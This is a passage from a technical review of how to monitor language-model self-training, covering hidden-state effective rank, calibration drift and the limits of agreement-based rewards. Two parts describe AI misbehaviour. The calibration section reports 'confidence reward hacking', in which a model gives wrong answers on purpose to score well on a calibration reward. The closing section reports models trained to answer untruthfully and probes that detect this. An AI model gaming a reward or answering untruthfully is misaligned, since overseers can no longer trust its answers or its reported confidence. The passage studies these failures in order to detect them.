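If a real model reached the constant solution, its hidden states would still differ slightly between questions, and centring would leave only those differences. Effective rank ignores scale, so 100 states that differ only by random noise in 1,000 dimensions have a centred effective rank above 90. The constant solution would then appear to have by far the richest hidden states of the four. Recording the total variance next to the rank prevents this mistake, because the variance would be close to zero.

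In this simple case, the effective rank gives no information beyond a count of the letters, because its uncentred eigenvalue version is exactly 2 to the power of the pooled answer entropy.

Real hidden states also encode what the question is about. Suppose the exam has 25 topics with four questions each, one for each letter, and every state is the sum of an answer vector and a topic vector, where all these vectors are perpendicular and have the same length. With centring, the eigenvalue version gives 19.1 when the answers are balanced and 24 when the model always answers A. Losing all information about the answer *raises* the effective rank here because the answer directions had the largest variance, and the remaining variance is spread evenly across the topic directions. The original formula gives 25.3 and 24, a slight fall, so even the direction of the change can depend on which formula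 the developer chose.

### Choices to fix before training

The first choice is which layer to measure, because damage can affect late layers but not early ones. The second is which token positions to use. Some studies use only the last token of each text, others average over the tokens of a response, and others treat every token as a separate row of the matrix.

If the rows of the matrix are the hidden states at successive tokens of a single response, the rank measures how much the hidden state changes as the model writes. If each row comes from a different question, the rank measures how differently the model represents the questions. A model that answers every question with the same letter could still have a high rank within each response, because its hidden state changes as it reasons.

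A centred matrix of $N$ hidden states has a rank of at most $N-1$, so 200 canaries give a rank of at most 199, even if the model's states have several thousand dimensions. Garrido and colleagues use 25,600 images. The measurement needs no labels, so the developer can use thousands of texts from the training pool or elsewhere, and should use the same number every time.

Most importantly, the texts should be the same at every checkpoint. The developer saves a set of prompts with responses and feeds them to each checkpoint, instead of having it generate new responses. This method is called teacher forcing.

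### When the text changes and the network doesn't

A hidden state depends on the network's parameters and on the text the network has read. If each checkpoint generates its own responses, the effective rank can change even when the network represents any given text exactly as before.

The simplest cause is length. A response of 10 tokens has 10 hidden states per layer, so its effective rank can't exceed 10. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of the whole response made the answers very short, and this alone would lower the rank within a response. Repetition also lowers the rank, because repeated phrases tend to produce similar states. But the collapsed model in Shafayat et al. wrote nearly random words before its answer, which might well raise the rank.

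Running both models on both sets of texts separates the two effects. The numbers below are invented.

| Network | Rank on the base model's responses | Rank on the trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 26 |
| Trained model | 39 | 25 |

Measuring each model on its own responses would show effective rank falling from 40 to 25, but nearly all of that fall comes from the text. The frozen base model also drops to 26 when it reads the trained model's responses. Without that second measurement, a developer might conclude that training had damaged the network. Fixed texts also have a weakness, because the trained model may no longer write anything like them. The full comparison covers both cases and takes only two extra passes over the saved texts.

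### Rank in training that works

Effective rank can fall during healthy training, so a fall is not by itself a reliable sign of collapse. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applied the eigenvalue version to the last token of each text in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verified rewards.

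After 2,400 steps of training with verified rewards, the model scored higher than its starting point at pass@16 on a set of competition problems but lower at pass@256. An intermediate checkpoint also scored higher than the final model at pass@256. The fall in rank thus accompanied both a gain at pass@16 and a narrowing visible at pass@256. These results come from one model and one benchmark, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

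Researchers found that the effective rank of several models' hidden states fell twice during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. The first fall was harmful. It came at the very start and was sharp, and the models' output was repetitive and ignored the context. The rank then rose two- to threefold before falling again. The second fall was useful, as the models made most of their progress on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, during it. A developer therefore couldn't have told from the falling rank alone whether the change was harmful or useful.

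Li and colleagues also tested which directions a model needs. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about the same as guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. The participation ratio depends mainly on the high-variance directions, so it could stay almost unchanged if a model lost the low-variance ones that mattered here.

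### A rising score and a falling rank

The latest training stage can also go well while the model gets harder to train on the next task. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four kinds of data in turn. After each stage, they measured the effective rank on the same 12,000 prompts and responses, divided by the number of dimensions. They then gave a copy of the model a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and recorded its score.

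| After | Score on the stage's own task | Effective rank (share of dimensions) | Score on a new task after brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The target score dips slightly after the code stage, although the paper describes its rise as monotonic. Each stage also has its own target task, so the column doesn't track a single ability. The fall in the last column is more informative, because it suggests that a model can do well on its current task while losing some of its capacity to learn others.

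It is less clear whether the drop in rank causes the drop in new-task score. Both fall at every stage, but anything else that changes steadily over training would also correlate with the falling score. A short refresher stage on general instructions raised the rank from 0.58 to 0.64 and the new-task score from 60.7 to 65.2, but it also gave the model more varied training data, which could have improved the score directly. The tables give no error margins for these figures.

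Liu and colleagues found that the rank fell during supervised fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues found that it rose. The two groups used different models. Liu and colleagues also measured tokens throughout the text, not only the last one, and in most runs they trained small add-on matrices. Any of these differences could help explain the opposite results, but nobody seems to have varied them one at a time. A developer therefore can't assume that the rank will normally rise or normally fall, even in ordinary fine-tuning.

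### A web agent that failed in two ways

The clearest evidence against a simple rank alarm comes from Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations to click, type and navigate on simple web pages, and trained it further using GRPO with a verified reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The 18 runs differed in settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

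They tested every model on the same 55 episodes, always taking the model's most probable action. None of the runs clearly beat the starting model, and higher learning rates made performance worse. They also gave the models the same 1,999 situations and computed the effective rank of the hidden states at layer 35, near the output. On these situations, they counted how often each model's most probable next token matched the starting model's.

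| Model | Learning rate | Tasks completed | Effective rank at layer 35 | Same next token as the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 49.1% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Unchanged | 0.000003 | 52.7% | 10.1 | 100% |
| Degraded | 0.00001 | 33.3% | 1.2 | 7% to 50% |
| Destroyed | 0.00002 | 0% | 13.9 | 0% |

The degraded models lost nearly all of their late-layer rank but still completed a third of the tasks. The destroyed models completed none, and 98% of their attempts produced invalid output, yet their rank was higher than before training. An alarm for low rank would therefore have flagged the degraded models but missed the destroyed ones. Every model read the same inputs, so differences in the text can't explain the result.

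In the degraded models, the effective rank fell only in the late layers. It stayed normal in layers 6 to 18, so a developer who measured only a middle layer would have missed the drop.

Gan and colleagues then restored one group of weights at a time to its values from before reinforcement learning. They scored the resulting models on the tasks that the starting model completed between 20% and 80% of the time.

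| Weights restored | Degraded model | Destroyed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 0% |
| Token embeddings | 14.0% | 0% |
| Attention | 37.1% | 0% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 40.0% | 2.9% |
| All three | 37.1% | 37.1% |

Restoring either the attention weights or the feed-forward blocks repaired the degraded model, while restoring a random set of weights of similar size only brought it to 19.3% on average. The token embeddings had moved the most during training but contributed little to the failure. In the destroyed model, restoring any single group of weights was not enough to repair it. The repairs show which weights contain the damage, but not whether the lost rank caused the failures, since restoring a whole group of weights changes much more than the rank.

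In a separate experiment, Gan and colleagues chose ten tasks on which the starting model did better when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. Training raised success on these tasks from 20% to 42%, and the rank went from 6.9 to 7.1. A run that got worse had a rank of 3.2. They conclude that rank rises and falls with ability at this model size. There is some evidence that rank falls when ability falls, but such a small increase in a single checkpoint is very weak evidence that rank rises when ability improves, since the measured rank of healthy 4-billion-parameter models varied from about 6.4 to 10.1 across their analyses. The destroyed models also contradict the general claim, because their rank rose as they lost their ability.

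### The same test on a larger model

With 8 billion parameters, the pattern in the ranks was the same, but its connection to behaviour was different.

| Learning rate | Effective rank at layer 35 | Same next token as the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.6 | |
| 0.000003 | 15.1 | 100% |
| 0.000005 | 14.4 | 73% |
| 0.000008 | 1.8 | 78% |
| 0.00001 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 0.00002 | 19.6 | 0% |

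At a learning rate of 0.00001, the rank fell from 13.6 to 1.9, but the model's predictions stayed the same in 95% of the situations. Gan and colleagues conclude that the larger model can lose late-layer rank without changing what it predicts, and they limit their account of rank and ability to the smaller model.

The larger model may also have suffered some harm, though the drop in rank was a poor guide to how much. One of the 8-billion-parameter runs at this learning rate completed 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 47.3% for its starting model, and the difference was significant under the paper's test. Agreement on single tokens can also hide changes in longer outputs. If an action takes ten tokens and each has an independent 95% chance of staying the same, only about 60% of actions will stay the same.

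These results come from one benchmark, one model family and a few checkpoints for each kind of failure. One good counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a healthy rank guarantees a healthy model, and these results provide it. They don't show how often a destroyed model keeps its rank, or whether a self-generated reward would produce either failure.

### When the rank comes back

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested whether restoring the rank of a collapsed model's hidden states means that the model has recovered, as a developer might assume. They used small language models during pretraining and made them collapse by weakening the skip connections, which carry each token's vector unchanged past a layer. They measured the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction where it is largest.

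Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded a higher rank never repaired the collapse. The term's gradient hardly reached the weights that had to change. Restoring the skip connections usually brought the rank back if they were restored far enough and soon enough. But all 42 models that recovered their rank this way still had a text-prediction loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than that of a healthy model at the same step. Part of that gap may come from the training time they lost while collapsed.

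These networks had only about 10 million parameters, and the collapse was artificial. Still, the result is a good reason to rerun the canaries after an apparent recovery rather than rely on the measurement that detected the problem.

### Rank as a sign of exploration

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, propose a more favourable reading of a high rank. They treat the effective rank of the hidden states within a response as a measure of exploration, meaning how many different ideas the reasoning covers. They also measure how the rank grows as the response gets longer. If $m_j$ is the effective rank of everything up to the $j$th measuring point, its deviation from the earlier average is

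$$\delta_j=m_j-\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}m_i.$$

The "velocity" is the average deviation over the response, and the "acceleration" is the average change from one deviation to the next. For ranks of 4, 7, 9 and 10, the deviations are 3, 3.5 and 3.33, which gives a velocity of 3.28 and an acceleration of 0.17. Both describe growth within one response, not change over training.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with verified rewards. Both got better at mathematics, but the average rank within a response rose in Qwen and fell in Llama. Wrong responses often had a higher rank and velocity than correct ones. A high rank is therefore hard to interpret as useful exploration, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can reflect reasoning that drifts away from the solution.

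Acceleration was consistently higher in correct responses, so it looked better than the other two measures. However, with $K$ measuring points, the intermediate deviations cancel and the acceleration is just $(\delta_K-\delta_2)/(K-2)$, so it depends only on the first and last deviations and the length of the response. Wrong responses are often longer than correct ones, and length alone could produce part of the difference in all three measures. Comparing correct and wrong responses of equal length would help show how much of the difference is due to length.

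Huang and colleagues averaged the hidden states within each response and found that the effective rank of these averages across many questions rose along with accuracy. Li and colleagues found that the rank fell during training with verified rewards. The results need not conflict. Huang and colleagues measured rank on the responses the model was writing at the time, so their figures combine changes in the text with changes in the network.

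Huang and colleagues also added these measures to the training signal as a bonus and report gains of up to 21.4 points on a set of Chinese university entrance questions. If the gains hold up, they show that such a bonus can improve training with verified rewards, but not that the rank can be used to diagnose a run. With a self-generated reward, the bonus might do harm, because a model could raise its rank by rambling before it gives the popular answer. As with pooled entropy, the rank is no longer independent evidence about a run once it is part of the reward.

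### Runs with a self-generated reward

None of these studies measured effective rank under a self-generated reward. The reinforcement learning experiments used verified rewards, and Liu and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. We therefore don't know how effective rank changes as a model settles on its majority answers or moves towards giving the same answer to every question.

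*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a majority-vote reward on AIME 2025, where nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. The vote share climbed towards 1 while accuracy fell to zero. If the model kept a separate wrong answer for each problem, its hidden states could have stayed as varied as before. If it gave the same answer to every problem, they might have converged in the last layers. Counting the distinct answers would take less computation than measuring effective rank and would distinguish these cases, but the rank could show whether the network had also lost its ability to distinguish the problems. The 30 problems of AIME 2025 allow a centred rank of at most 29, which is too low for this purpose, so the developer would need a larger set of fixed texts.

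Groups that have saved checkpoints from collapsed runs could make this measurement without new training. They would run each checkpoint on the same few thousand texts and compute the rank and total variance at several layers. Comparing the results with canary accuracy at each checkpoint would show whether the rank changed before the answers went wrong, afterwards or not at all. Until someone does this, canary accuracy is worth checking even when the rank is stable, and especially when it changes unexpectedly.

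## Measuring calibration drift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Training can upset this match without changing any answers, because the model may become more certain of the answers it already preferred. A developer can detect this calibration drift by comparing confidence with canary accuracy at each checkpoint. Under a self-generated reward, however, the developer's measure of confidence is often the same quantity that training increases.

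### Three sources of confidence

The developer first has to choose a measure of the model's confidence. One option is the vote share. For answers in sentences, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 samples at temperature 1, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the share of the largest group. Another option is the token probability of the answer, such as the probability of "B" after a multiple-choice question. The developer can also ask the model to state a percentage.

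These sources can give different results. When a model writes out its reasoning, the answer token mostly repeats the conclusion, so its probability may be close to 1 in every sample. The samples may still reach different answers, which only the vote share would show.

The confidence percentages that models state are often uninformative. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model stated its highest confidence 97.7% of the time. Stated confidence also depends on how the developer asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The developer should therefore choose the prompt and conversation format before training and keep them the same throughout.

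### Calibration error, Brier score and discrimination

To compute the calibration error, the developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|a_b-c_b\big|,\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $a_b$ is their accuracy, and $c_b$ is their average confidence. In the Brier score, $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

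Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can do well on either calibration or discrimination (how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) and badly on the other. If a model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, its calibration error is 0, but its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score depends on both properties, so you can't tell from the score alone which one changed.

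The table below gives the results for the invented exam, with the vote share as the confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Majority answer right | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| CONSTANT | 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| LOCKED | 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| WRONG-RULE | 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| SOUND | 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

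With confidence fixed at 1, the calibration error and the Brier score both equal the error rate, so they give no information beyond canary accuracy. The same happens in real runs whenever confidence barely moves. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step run in which a 14-billion-parameter model's stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Its calibration error ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, but in nearly every window it equaled the stated confidence minus the accuracy.

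The exam's base model starts with an AUROC of 0.5 because it is equally confident on every question. A real base model usually starts higher. Suppose it had a confidence of 0.7 on 50 questions, 40 of them right, and 0.4 on the other 50, 20 of them right. Its AUROC would be 0.71. Raising its confidence to 1 on every answer would reduce that to 0.5, even though its answers stayed the same.

### When the reward is the confidence

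Majority-voting rewards raise the majority answer's vote share, and entropy and self-certainty rewards raise token probabilities. A developer who uses either quantity to measure confidence will see it rise whether or not the answers improve.

Calibration error can fall before it rises. In the exam, the base model is underconfident: its vote share is 0.5, but 60% of its majority answers are right. Training towards LOCKED raises the vote share without changing the majority answers, so the calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0 when the vote share reaches 0.6, then climbs to 0.40.

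Nakkiran and colleagues found this underconfidence in real base models. When the models wrote out their reasoning on school-level mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. The same models were well calibrated when they answered immediately. Further training often left models overconfident. A developer therefore needs to know the base model's initial calibration before treating an early fall in calibration error as a good sign.

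Reports on confidence rewards sometimes confuse calibration with discrimination. A correlation between confidence and accuracy only shows discrimination. A model that is 99% confident in its right answers and 95% confident in its wrong ones has a perfect correlation but very poor calibration. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which introduced an entropy reward, cites this correlation as a sign that the model is well calibrated overall, though it acknowledges that overconfidence can make the method fail catastrophically.

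### What one temperature can undo

If training has only changed the scale of the model's confidence, the developer can correct it afterwards. They divide the model's log-probabilities for the possible answers by a temperature $T$, rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled answers. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its chosen answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human feedback, but warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature can't correct.

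The sharpening theorem suggests one reason why. Suppose a calibrated base model has confidences of 0.62 and 0.88 on two kinds of two-option question. With $\beta=1$, ten full updates add 10 to the log-odds of each preferred option, raising them from 0.5 and 2 to 10.5 and 12. A temperature of about 10 restores the original average confidence, but the two values become 0.74 and 0.77. Their order is preserved, but most of the difference between them is lost. Subtracting 10 from the log-odds would have restored both values exactly.

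The calibration error would be close to 0 despite this loss, because both values fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where average confidence matches average accuracy. The Brier score, however, rises from 0.170 to 0.183.

### Repeated self-training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque's *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) is the most detailed study of confidence under self-training. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 3,000 factual questions without written reasoning, then used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to train it on its own answers for two passes. They repeated this for five rounds, with three random seeds. They tested every version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions and used the token probabilities of the option letters as the measure of confidence.

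The starting model was right on 57.3% of the questions, with an average confidence of 96.3%. Anything that made it less confident would have reduced its calibration error, so the researchers first fitted a temperature (about 10.5) on half of the questions. They kept this temperature in later rounds and measured how far confidence exceeded accuracy on the other half.

| Measure | Before | After five rounds |
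|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, change from a calibrated start | 0 | +0.049 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The small change in AUROC is within the noise. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell clearly in all three seeds. The ranking therefore got worse among the most confident answers, which users are most likely to trust.

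Sumit and colleagues conclude that most of the change is in scale, which a temperature can undo. Their calibration errors for the ordinary loop are weak evidence for this. The error was 0.074 at the start and 0.090 after five rounds with the original temperature, and refitting the temperature on labels reduced it only to 0.089. Much of each figure may be noise, since a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured error of about 0.06 with 300 questions in ten evenly filled bins.

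The evidence is stronger for a variant whose confidence moved further. It used focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. This made the model underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.147 at the original temperature. Refitting the temperature on labels reduced the error to 0.091. A label-free method, which picks the temperature that restores the calibrated starting model's average entropy, reduced it to 0.094. After label-free refitting, the focal-loss model had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the ordinary loop. These AUROC figures compare training methods, so they don't measure how much self-training reduced discrimination.

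The label-free method works here because accuracy hardly changed. If training makes a model more accurate, its confidence *should* rise, and restoring the old entropy would prevent that. In the exam, the method would lower the confidence of a version of SOUND from just below 1 to about 0.5, even though its accuracy is 95%.

Sumit and colleagues also explain why the ordinary loop sharpened the model. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average gradient is zero:

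$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0.$$

Their loop differed from this by fitting each answer twice and cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling. When they removed both changes, the entropy of the model's own answers stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last measured one, though they ran this with only one seed.

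This explanation is also the main reason not to assume that their results hold for self-generated rewards. A majority-vote reward multiplies each gradient by an advantage, so the average gradient is no longer zero and the model sharpens even with exact samples. Their closest test to a self-generated reward was a run that kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round. Its confidence rose 4.6 points above its accuracy, while a run that kept a random half had confidence within half a point of accuracy. That comparison also used one seed.

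### Overconfidence under verified rewards

Verified rewards can make models overconfident too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO raised the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

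Ma and colleagues argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones, making the correct ones more probable raises average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that the gradients of the two objectives have a negative inner product under these conditions.

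The proof treats accuracy as fixed, although the same update changes it. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong to right responses raises average confidence by 0.1 points and accuracy by 1 point, so the gap between them narrows. Confidence can't differ by more than 1 between right and wrong responses, so moving probability from wrong to right responses never widens the gap. The growing overconfidence in the experiments must have another source, such as training that raises the confidence of individual responses, since the proof holds that confidence constant.

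GRPO's division by the standard deviation is one possible source of calibration drift. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random outcomes. GRPO made them highly overconfident, while two related algorithms without this division left them well calibrated. But the reward in that study scored the predicted probabilities directly. Removing the division is unlikely to fix overconfidence under majority voting, which rewards certainty.

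A developer could also reward calibration directly, but a model trained only on that reward can learn to give wrong answers on purpose. If the reward is the negative Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets the maximum reward of 0. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, gets −0.24 on average. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), training on a calibration reward alone reduced accuracy to about 3%. Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer removes the incentive, because a model with success probability $p$ then gets at most $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, which increases with $p$.

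Such rewards can damage the ranking even when they improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard training of this kind improved calibration error and Brier score but worsened AUROC.

### Measurements under self-generated rewards

There is little direct evidence on calibration drift under self-generated rewards. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) leaves the effect on calibration to future work, and no published majority-vote run seems to track calibration error and AUROC throughout training.

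Jin, Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring calibration drift in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four rewards based on certainty. By step 100, average self-certainty had risen from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, while a model trained with verified rewards reached only 24.5. The accuracy of the model rewarded for self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. Self-certainty isn't a probability, so we can't calculate a calibration error from these figures, but they show certainty rising without a matching gain in accuracy.

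van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, report more favourable results. They ranked ten responses per question by the frozen model's confidence in the final answer and trained on those rankings. With one training algorithm, PPO, calibration error fell in four of six comparisons and rose slightly in the other two. The largest fall was from 16.1% to 5.1%, on elementary science questions. With another algorithm, DPO, it rose in five of six.

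These results are compatible with the others because the rankings came from a frozen model, so the confidence that set the reward couldn't rise during training. van Niekerk and colleagues warn that repeated rounds could create a feedback loop. Some of their calibration errors also mostly reflect accuracy. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the Qwen model's accuracy and calibration error add up to between 96% and 100% under every method.

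Agreement among samples can also be a poor training target for stated confidence, even when the agreement itself is fairly well calibrated. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), agreement among ten samples had a calibration error of 0.093 before training. After training the model to match its stated confidence to that agreement, the error was 0.432 and the AUROC was 0.443, which is worse than chance.

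*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration error rose when models repeatedly revised their answers. Most of the experiments used prompting without changing the model's parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about training. The paper also tested recalibrating before, during and after the revisions, but its abstract and introduction differ on which works best.

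### A procedure for monitoring a run

Before training, the developer splits the canaries in half at random and fits a temperature to the base model on one half. They keep this temperature, the bins and the source of confidence for the whole run. At each checkpoint, they measure the calibration error on the other half, first with the original temperature and then with one refitted on the first half. Swapping the halves and averaging the results lets them measure the error on every canary.

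This works best with the token probabilities of short answers. Vote shares are harder to rescale, because a unanimous vote stays at 1 at any temperature. The developer should also store log-probabilities at full precision. In Sumit and colleagues' study, the starting model's confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions, and rounding would have turned many of these into ties.

| Error at the original temperature | Error after refitting | AUROC | What probably changed |
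|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Back to its starting level | Steady | The scale of the confidence |
| Higher | Back to its starting level | Lower | The ranking, and perhaps the scale too |
| Higher | Still higher | Steady | The gap differs between low and high confidence |

The second row is the easiest to misread. If LOCKED gave every answer a probability of 0.9999, a single temperature could lower them all to 0.6, matching its accuracy, and bring the calibration error to 0. Every answer would still have the same confidence, so the confidence couldn't be used to identify the wrong ones.

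AUROC can also fall because a model has improved. In the earlier example with confidences of 0.7 and 0.4, suppose training corrects 25 of the 30 wrong answers with low confidence without changing any confidences. Accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, but AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.40 because most of the remaining errors have high confidence. To check for this, the developer can recompute AUROC for both models on the 75 questions that stayed right or stayed wrong. In this example it is 0.50 both before and after training, so the fall came entirely from the corrected answers.

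### How many canaries this takes

The signed gap between average confidence and accuracy needs the fewest canaries. If 18 of 200 canaries change between right and wrong, the change in this gap has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A drift of 4.9 points, as Sumit and colleagues found, would be 2.3 standard errors.

Calibration error needs many more canaries because it sums the absolute gaps across bins, so noise in different bins never cancels. With ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model averages a measured error of about 0.07 on 200 canaries and 0.03 on 1,000. Using the same canaries and bins throughout helps, but the error due to noise still shrinks as confidences concentrate in the top bin, which can hide part of a real increase in calibration error.

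With 200 canaries, 120 of them answered correctly, the standard error of AUROC is about 0.037 when the true value is 0.7. That is small enough to detect a fall to 0.5. Detecting a fall of 0.05 between two checkpoints with 80% probability takes roughly 830 canaries, if the correlation between the two readings is 0.5. At 95% accuracy, 200 canaries include only ten wrong answers, which doubles the standard error to about 0.07.

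## Telling an informative wrong solution from a right one

WRONG-RULE and LOCKED have the same calibration error, AUROC and accuracy on the exam, but they will behave differently on new questions. LOCKED's errors have no topic in common, so they don't help predict which question it will get wrong next. WRONG-RULE will get every further question about a common misconception wrong, with full confidence.

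### The relabelling argument

Suppose eight samples for 18 × 15 give 270 (the correct answer) five times, 260 twice and 280 once. Swapping the 270s and 260s would make the majority answer wrong, but the vote share would still be 5/8, the semantic entropy would still be 1.30 bits, and five samples would still earn the majority-vote reward.

In general, let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the answers sampled for a question, and let $\sigma$ be a relabelling that exchanges the possible answers one for one. A statistic $T$ depends only on which samples agree if

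$$T(a_1,\dots,a_n)=T(\sigma(a_1),\dots,\sigma(a_n))$$

for every $\sigma$. Vote share, the lead over the runner-up, semantic entropy and the majority-vote reward all have this property when answers are numbers or letters.

LOCKED is wrong on 40 of the 100 exam questions. Swapping its answer with the correct one on those 40 gives a model that is right on all 100, while swapping its answer with a wrong one on the other 60 instead gives a model that is wrong on all 100. $T$ is the same for all three models, so agreement alone is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

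Recording the whole run doesn't help tell an informative wrong solution from a right one. If the same relabelling applied at every checkpoint, including the base model, the flip rate, the number of changed majority answers and any history of contested answers would stay the same. Yan and colleagues' vote thresholds have the same limit.

Pooled answer entropy depends on the distribution of answers across all questions, so relabelling each question separately can change it. It can therefore detect CONSTANT, but it stays the same under a relabelling that keeps the answers equally balanced.

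Agreement correlates with accuracy on many sets of questions. But the correlation depends on the model and the questions, and a developer needs evidence other than agreement to establish it.

### What can break the symmetry

A trusted label distinguishes a right solution from an informative wrong one because it specifies one answer. An outside check also does this if it treats answers differently for reasons unrelated to the vote. For example, checking with a calculator confirms 270 and rules out 260, regardless of how many samples gave each answer.

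The reasoning is also evidence of whether an answer is right. A reader can see that 180 + 90 = 260 is a mistake even if all eight samples contain it. Reasoning is weaker evidence than a label, because a model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and a second model judging the argument may share the misconception behind it.

Finally, the developer can assume that the base model's most common answer is usually right on questions of this kind. Consistency training normally relies on this kind of assumption, although wrong votes can still improve a model. Canaries from the same source as the training questions can justify the assumption. For questions that nobody can label, the developer has to extrapolate from other questions, and that extrapolation is likely to fail on common misconceptions.

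### Hidden states

The relabelling argument applies only to statistics computed from answers. Hidden states also depend on what an answer means, so swapping 270 and 260 would change the vectors and could change a measure computed from them.

Effective rank captures little of this, because it doesn't change when all the vectors are rotated. In the simplest version of the exam, the uncentred rank stays at 4 under any relabelling that keeps the answers balanced.

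A probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, does depend on direction. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to answer untruthfully in some contexts. Probes on the middle layers generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones, so the models still represented the right answer while giving a wrong one. The paper also reports that standard anomaly detectors could flag when a model was answering untruthfully, without any labelled examples.

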